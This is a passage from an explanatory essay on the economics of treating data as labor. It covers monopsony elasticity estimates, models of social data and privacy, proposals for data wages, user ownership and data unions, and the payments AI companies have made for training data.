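*Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026), a survey of research on employers' power, reports that most estimates of the elasticity *e* lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. An elasticity of 2 implies that workers get two-thirds of their marginal value.

On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the elasticity is far lower. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues cited an unfinished study of the site, later published as *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020). Dube, Jacobs and colleagues analyzed a large collection of tasks scraped from the site, using machine learning to separate differences in pay from other differences that might attract workers. They also reanalyzed five experiments that had set pay at random. Both methods gave elasticities of around 0.1, so a 10 percent raise would bring in only about 1 percent more labor.

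This is surprising because workers on the site can change employers with a few clicks. In Good Authority's *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren't*, Suresh Naidu, one of the researchers, said the site was arguably the archetype of a laissez-faire market, and that there was evidence that the people posting tasks were using their power.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues reason that if small employers have this much power, Google and Facebook must have more. They also mention their own unfinished work on a Microsoft program that gives users loyalty points for searching with Bing. They estimated "even smaller elasticities" in the number of searches among active users, but gave no figures and don't seem to have published the estimate since.

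The Bing result is weak evidence. It measures only whether people who had already joined searched more often, so it leaves out anyone whom higher rewards might have drawn away from Google. Allcott and colleagues found that many Google users they paid to try Bing wanted to keep using it, which suggests that money can move people between search engines. People also need only so many searches, and a user who makes up extra ones to collect points isn't supplying useful data.

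Low elasticities support the complaint about fairness better than the claim about lost output. If marginal value and elasticity both stay constant, the formula implies:

| Supply elasticity | Pay, as a share of marginal value | Amount supplied, as a share of the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 79% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 44% |

At a supply elasticity of 0.1, suppliers who would have earned $100 in a competitive market earn about $7 but still supply 79 percent as much data. The lost output is worth much less than the money transferred from suppliers to the buyer. If people would supply their data whatever the price, the elasticity is zero, and the buyer pays nothing and loses no data.

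Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues nevertheless conclude that monopsony may be blocking "potential productivity gains". They could be right if payment improves the quality of data, an effect these elasticities don't measure. The calculation also extrapolates a long way, because raising pay from 9 to 100 percent of marginal value would be an elevenfold increase, and people might respond quite differently to that than to a small raise.

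The formula also doesn't show what a particular buyer pays. Caldwell and colleagues stress that minimum wages, ideas of fairness and the effect of pay on effort can all move wages away from what it predicts. Online work also differs between platforms. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) found that workers on platforms for short-term remote jobs captured a substantial share of the gains, even though job seekers far outnumbered jobs, partly because the workers were different enough from each other to avoid competing directly. The same may be true of skilled translators, but probably not of people scrolling through a news feed.

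"Should We Treat Data as Labor?" adds a less standard argument, that platforms profit from users' ignorance. An ordinary monopsonist only pays low wages, but platforms that grew by funding free services with advertising also have an interest in keeping users from realizing that their data is worth anything, because users who knew might ask to be paid. This is plausible, but elasticities are not evidence for it.

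### When other people's data reveals the same thing

A platform may also pay a user little because it already knows so much about them from other people's data. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Too Much Data* with an example of two users, here called Ann and Bea, whose characteristics are correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and full information about each is worth 1 to the platform. Ann values her privacy at 0.5 and Bea values hers at 2.

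If their data were unrelated, the market would work well. Ann would sell for 0.5, since the platform values her information more than she does, and Bea would keep hers. But with a correlation of 0.9, Ann's data accounts for 81 percent (0.9 squared) of the variation in Bea's. Bea can protect only the other 19 percent by refusing to sell, so she will accept 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. Once Bea sells, Ann also has only 19 percent left to protect, so she accepts 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095.

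The platform therefore pays 0.475 for information worth 2 to it. That is even less than the 0.5 it would have paid for Ann's data alone, because buying Bea's data lowers Ann's price. The women lose privacy they value at 2.5, so total welfare falls by 0.5. Bea ends up 1.62 worse off whether she sells or not, so her selling for 0.38 doesn't show that she cares little about privacy. The formal model adds random noise to the data, which changes the amounts but not the mechanism.

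At these prices, Ann and Bea could both refuse to sell, because neither would want to sell if she expected the other to refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers. But the platform could also offer Ann slightly more than 0.5, which she would accept whatever Bea did, and learn most of what it wants to know about Bea without paying her.

Competition between platforms doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a version of the model with two platforms, users can spread out so that fewer similar people reveal their data to the same company. This may raise the price of their data, but users lose some of the benefit of being on the same network. Acemoglu and colleagues show that competition can leave total welfare lower than under a monopoly, though the market is still efficient in some cases, such as when users' data is uncorrelated. They suggest a trusted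 intermediary that would transform the data so that it revealed nothing about people who had refused to share theirs.

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2021) cites the 2018 paper on how little users receive, and shows that the gap between the price of data and its social value widens as the number of users grows. In its model, an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. The intermediary has to pay each consumer only for what that person's data adds to everyone else's.

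Suppose all consumers have the same taste for a new product, each has one noisy impression of it, and the noise varies as much as the taste. By the model's formulas, the consumers would together receive 37.5 percent of what the producer pays if there were two of them, 1.5 percent if there were ten, and 0.015 percent if there were a hundred.

The result is different when other people's data, on its own, reveals nothing about a person. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of health data from patients whose needs are independent but whose reports share a common error. Pooling the reports helps remove the error, so every patient's report is useful. The intermediary would then have to pay consumers more than the producer would pay for the data, so the trade wouldn't happen even if it were good for society.

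Both models deal with information about people, which a company can use to invade their privacy or charge them more. They apply less directly to AI training. A language model that learns grammar from a blog post doesn't learn anything private about other bloggers, although their posts may still make this one unnecessary. The factory workers in Tamil Nadu are perhaps closer to Ann and Bea. If a robot learns the job from one worker's recording, a colleague who refuses to wear a camera may lose the job anyway.

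Acemoglu and colleagues also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about quantity. "Should We Treat Data as Labor?" argues that free data leaves AI with too little good material, while Acemoglu and colleagues see low prices as a symptom of too much sharing. Each could be right about different data, since there can be too few careful translations and too many personal profiles. But paying people more for their profiles would encourage more of them to sell, which would make the problem worse in a case like Bea's.

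## Whether payment, ownership or data unions would help users

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues name three sources of countervailing power that could make platforms pay more for data: rival companies, a "data labor movement" and regulation. In their Brookings article, they call competition the most natural remedy but doubt it would be enough alone, because platforms gain so much from being large. They would add unions that can call a strike and laws that give users ownership of their data. They also raise the idea of a "minimum data wage", without settling how it would apply to work that people enjoy.

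Jonker is more skeptical about competition, because each of ten social networks could do without any particular user as easily as a single network could. This seems too pessimistic. A supermarket can also do without any particular shopper, but it cuts its prices when a rival opens, because many shoppers might leave at once. Still, competition would do little to raise the low marginal value of each person's data or reduce its overlap with other people's.

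### Requiring platforms to pay

The economist Joshua Gans replied to Posner and Weyl in May 2018, in *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense* on Digitopoly. He complained that people who propose paying users don't work out how platforms would change their prices in response, and he offered a simple model.

The model is algebraic, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose a service is worth 10*x* − *x*² to a user who supplies *x* units of data, because it works better with more data about the user, up to a point. Each unit costs the user 2 in inconvenience or lost privacy, so the user gains 8*x* − *x*² before paying for the service. This gain is largest at 4 units, where it equals 16. A monopolist charges 16 and earns 16, leaving the user no better off than without the service.

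If the law makes the company pay 2 per unit of data, and the company decides how much data users must supply, it still asks for 4 units. It pays the user 8 but raises its price by 8, from 16 to 24, so it earns 16 as before and the user still gains nothing.

If the user decides how much data to supply, the payment cancels the cost of supplying it, so the user supplies 5 units. The fifth unit adds only 1 to the value of the service but costs the user 2, so the law causes a loss of 1. The company charges 25, pays out 10 and earns 15, and the user still gains nothing.

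Things are different when the service is free and advertising pays for it, because the platform has no price to raise. Suppose the data brings in advertising revenue of 10*x* − *x*²/2. Without a required payment, the platform takes as much data as the user will put up with, which is 8 units. With one, it stops when another unit would earn less than it costs:

| Required pay per unit | Units of data used | Platform keeps | User gains | Total |
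|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 30 |

Gans compares this to a minimum wage, which can leave people better off but is likely to reduce how much data companies use. In this example, a payment of 4 raises the total, because the platform had been collecting data that cost the user more than the platform earned from it. A payment of 8 is too high, because the user would supply 8 units at that rate but the platform would take only 2.

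The platform could also offset the required payment by charging for the service. Without the law, charging would raise its earnings from 48 to 54, which may not be worth driving people away. With a required payment of 4, charging would raise its earnings from 18 to 54, and the user would again gain nothing. So a data wage would help users in this model only while the service stayed free, and it would give the platform a strong reason to start charging.

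Gans adds that people may want a platform to use their data, for instance to show them advertisements for things they would like to buy. A platform that has to pay for the data might stop using it.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is only one user and that the company knows exactly what the service is worth to that user and captures all of that value. Real customers value a service differently, so a single price leaves many of them with some gain. If a company paid for data and raised everyone's price to cover the cost, people who supplied a lot of data would gain at the expense of those who supplied little.

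The model also leaves out benefits to other people. A reader replied to Gans that data from Google's translation service helps Google in other markets, which may have different customers. Suppose each unit of data also earns the company 2 in such a market. The fifth unit is then worth supplying, and a payment of 2 gets the user to supply it, which raises the total from 24 to 25. This is close to the 2018 paper's argument that free data holds back production. But the company keeps the extra 1, so it would pay without any law requiring it to. Lanier, Weyl and their coauthors would still have to explain why companies don't pay, presumably by arguing that platforms have monopsony power and don't want users to learn that their data is valuable.

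Users in the model choose how much data to supply but can't improve its quality, which Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues care about at least as much as quantity. Payment could improve quality if the buyer can measure it. Klimes warns that otherwise people would flood the network with poor data, and asks how anyone would grade restaurant reviews without reviewers gaming the grades. Klimes also expects platforms to pay rich people more for the same clicks, because their shopping habits are worth more to advertisers.

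### Letting users own their data

Jones and Tonetti give a different reason to change the rules. Data is nonrival, meaning that any number of companies can use it at once without using it up. If every hospital trains skin-cancer software only on its own patients' images, each program learns from far fewer cases than it could. If the hospitals shared their images, patients would lose some privacy, but each hospital would still have all of its own images.

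Companies that own data may hoard it, because a rival that gets it might replace them. They also use more of it themselves than their customers would like. If consumers owned the data, they would sell it to many companies, since they don't fear being replaced, but they would hold some back to protect their privacy.

In the 2019 working-paper version of their numerical example, Jones and Tonetti find that it would be best for society if 56 percent of data were shared across companies. If consumers own their data, they sell 49 percent of it, and welfare reaches 99.5 percent of the best possible level. If companies own it, they sell 13 percent, and welfare reaches 92.5 percent. Banning data sales is by far the worst option, with welfare at about 40 percent.

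They offer these figures as an illustration, not an estimate for the US economy. The example treats every company's data as equally useful to every other company, which makes hoarding and bans look especially harmful. It also relies on their "casual guess" that data accounts for no more than 5 percent of national income. The ranking of the first two options mostly held when they varied the assumptions. Consumer ownership was usually better, and where it was worse, the difference was under 1 percent.

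A more important assumption is that consumers can't commit to selling their data to only one company. This is why initial ownership matters in Jones and Tonetti's model, even though economists often expect that it won't matter much who owns something at first if people can trade it freely. A real platform might require exclusivity in its terms of service and then hoard the data as before. User ownership would work as intended only if users couldn't give up the right to sell their data to other companies.

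The model supports user ownership without showing that anyone underpays data workers. It treats data as a by-product of consumption, so there is no data work to underpay. Because companies know that customers can sell their data, they charge almost 5 percent more for their products, which cancels what customers earn from the sales, a result similar to Gans's. Customers still benefit because more companies can learn from the data and the whole economy becomes more productive. That would be a good reason for user ownership even if the old exchange of data for services had been fair.

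Some evidence suggests that control matters to people. Jones and Tonetti cite a study by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, who found that genetic testing spread faster where patients controlled who else could see the results. They also cite a survey in which most of the MIT students asked were willing to give away the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza, which they take as a sign that small rewards can persuade people to share. The survey result is also a problem for individual ownership, since the friends had no say and received nothing.

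### Bargaining together

Weyl came to see this as a flaw in his own proposal. In the December 2020 essay for RadicalxChange, he wrote that data as labor had focused on bargaining for money and neglected other things users might want to bargain over, such as privacy, the quality of information and the demands on their attention. He called it ludicrous to have opened the chapter in *Radical Markets* with a story about a person induced to share data that is mostly about other people. He argued that most data is social, so individuals can't meaningfully own it, and that this is perhaps the strongest case for data unions.

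The example of Ann and Bea, whose data reveals a good deal about each other, shows what a union could do. Separately, they sold their data for 0.475, although they valued their privacy at 2.5 in total. A union would ask for at least 2.5, but the data is worth only 2 to the platform, so there would be no sale. Both women would be better off, even though they would receive no money. This is a good argument for collective control, but it gives little reason to hope that data will become a source of income.

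Posner and Weyl describe how a union might win higher pay. It would recruit users by promising them more for their data and, once it had enough members, threaten Facebook or Google with a strike. In the simplest version, members would stay off the site for a day. In a stronger one, they would always reach Facebook through the union's platform, which could shut off their access until the strike ended. Social Europe's *Can data-labour unions break the monopoly capture of data?* quotes the 2018 paper's version, in which the union "filters platform access to user data".

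Such a strike would also be a boycott, since the people who supply Facebook's data are also the audience for its advertisements. Posner and Weyl compare it to a strike in which autoworkers also stop buying cars. The network effects that normally keep people on Facebook would help the strikers, because people have less reason to visit the site when their friends stay away. Posner and Weyl also want the union to certify the quality of its members' data and help them develop their skills, which might answer part of Klimes's objection.

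Users would probably put more pressure on a company by boycotting it than by withdrawing their data. If a company uses data only to reduce an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of users, losing all the data from a tenth of them would increase the error by about 5 percent, and losing all the data from half would increase it by 41 percent. But people who merely stop using a site leave behind their old data and any model already trained on it.

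Jonker therefore thinks data strikes need legal support. He discusses three tactics from *Data Leverage* (2020): withholding data, feeding a platform misleading data, and giving data to a competitor that treats users better. All three require many people to act together. For withholding to work, users may also need a right to have their data deleted, like the one in European law, and a rule against continuing to use models trained on that data.

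Jonker compares unions with several alternatives. A data trust is an independent body that manages a particular body of data in its contributors' interest, while a union can also bargain over how a platform treats people in future. Individual ownership gives each user no more bargaining power than before. Compulsory data sharing between companies discourages them from collecting data, since they pay for it while rivals share the benefit. Jonker takes this last point from Cong and Mayer (2023), in *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms*. In their model, data improves a platform's service, which tends to concentrate power in the largest platform. Users acting separately ignore their own part in this, but a union could take it into account. Jonker prefers unions on balance but calls his comparison speculative, and no one has tested it on a large platform.

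Other supporters care less about money. Freedman's *Data Unions* (2023) proposes democratic control over pooled data because that data affects people's credit scores, mortgages and welfare payments. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) compares data cooperatives to labor unions and argues that users should know more about what companies collect and have more control over how companies profit from it.

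Competition law may obstruct data unions, because sellers who agree on a price can look like a cartel. Posner and Weyl note that an internet provider that organized a data strike would have to set itself up as a labor union to avoid antitrust charges. The term "labor" therefore has a practical legal use, whether or not clicking feels like work. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, take a more direct approach and ask governments to declare that joint bargaining by journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of information is legal. They argue that because copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price toward zero, and producers can earn a return only if something limits that competition.

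A union that limits competition could also create the problem that worries Jones and Tonetti. If the union withheld data to raise the price, or sold it exclusively to one company, fewer companies could learn from the data. Posner and Weyl expect that a union might prefer to sell to many companies, but they admit that it could abuse its power.

### What people have been paid

People have tried to organize. A data union called De Datavakbond started in the Netherlands in 2018, the Swiss cooperative MIDATA pools health data, and Driver's Seat pooled gig workers' driving records. But no data union seems to have won regular pay from a large platform by striking.

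An ordinary labor union has had the clearest success. Hollywood actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI copies of their faces and voices, and won a contract that requires studios to get their consent and pay them for such copies. The actors had leverage that Facebook users lack, because the studios couldn't easily make films without them.

AI companies have bought a lot of data, mostly from publishers and platforms. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly known deals made between 2016 and 2025. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them. The parties disclosed a price in only 16 of the 73.

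Some of the larger or more informative payments, including two from outside that collection, are:

| Payment | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's data licenses, to early 2024 | $203 million | Reddit, with nothing for the people who wrote the posts |
| OpenAI to News Corp | About $250 million over five years | The publisher |
| AI licenses from the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, 2024 | $75 million in two deals | The publisher |
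| AI license for HarperCollins books | $2,500 a book | Authors |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors, 2025 | About $3,000 a book, $1.5 billion in all | Authors and publishers |
| Expert work through the recruiter Mercor, 2025 | About $85 an hour on average | Doctors, lawyers and other specialists |

Only six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the people or organizations that produced the material. Four of these involve stock photographers, voice actors, musicians and book authors. In the other two, the AI companies Perplexity and ProRata share revenue with news publishers, who may or may not pass it on to their writers. None of the six pays people for searching, scrolling or posting.

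Jia and colleagues say that creators' royalties are almost zero compared with the $677.3 million in disclosed deals. This comparison is misleading because they count only the $2,500 that HarperCollins authors get for a single book, and the total would depend on how many books the license covered. They also acknowledge that their collection leans toward large, English-language and American deals. The collection is still good evidence that most deals give creators no stated share, but it can't show how much creators received overall.

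The sums are small compared with the $20,000 a year that Posner and Weyl hoped a family of four would receive. If the $677.3 million had been divided among the American public, each person would have received about $2, and many of the deals cover several years. Undisclosed deals could make the true total much larger, but ten times as much would still be only about $20 each.

Payments to authors don't look much like wages either. The HarperCollins money is a license fee for a book the author had already written. Anthropic's settlement compensated authors and publishers because the company had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training a model on books was lawful in itself, so the case gave authors no general right to payment for training. Ordinary users have also received money through the courts, in the $725 million settlement over Cambridge Analytica.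 That was more than all the disclosed data deals combined, but Meta, Facebook's parent company, was paying for a breach of privacy, not for anything users had produced.

Expert data work comes closest to what the 2018 paper described. Specialists write difficult questions, model answers and grading instructions for AI developers, and are paid by the hour. One company, Mercor, said in October 2025 that it was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day. At that rate, it would pay them as much in about fifteen months as all the disclosed deals were worth. This supports the claim that free data leaves out skilled work and that money can bring it in. But developers began paying experts without a data union or a data wage. They pay them because few others can do the work, so they have little reason to pay someone for an ordinary search.
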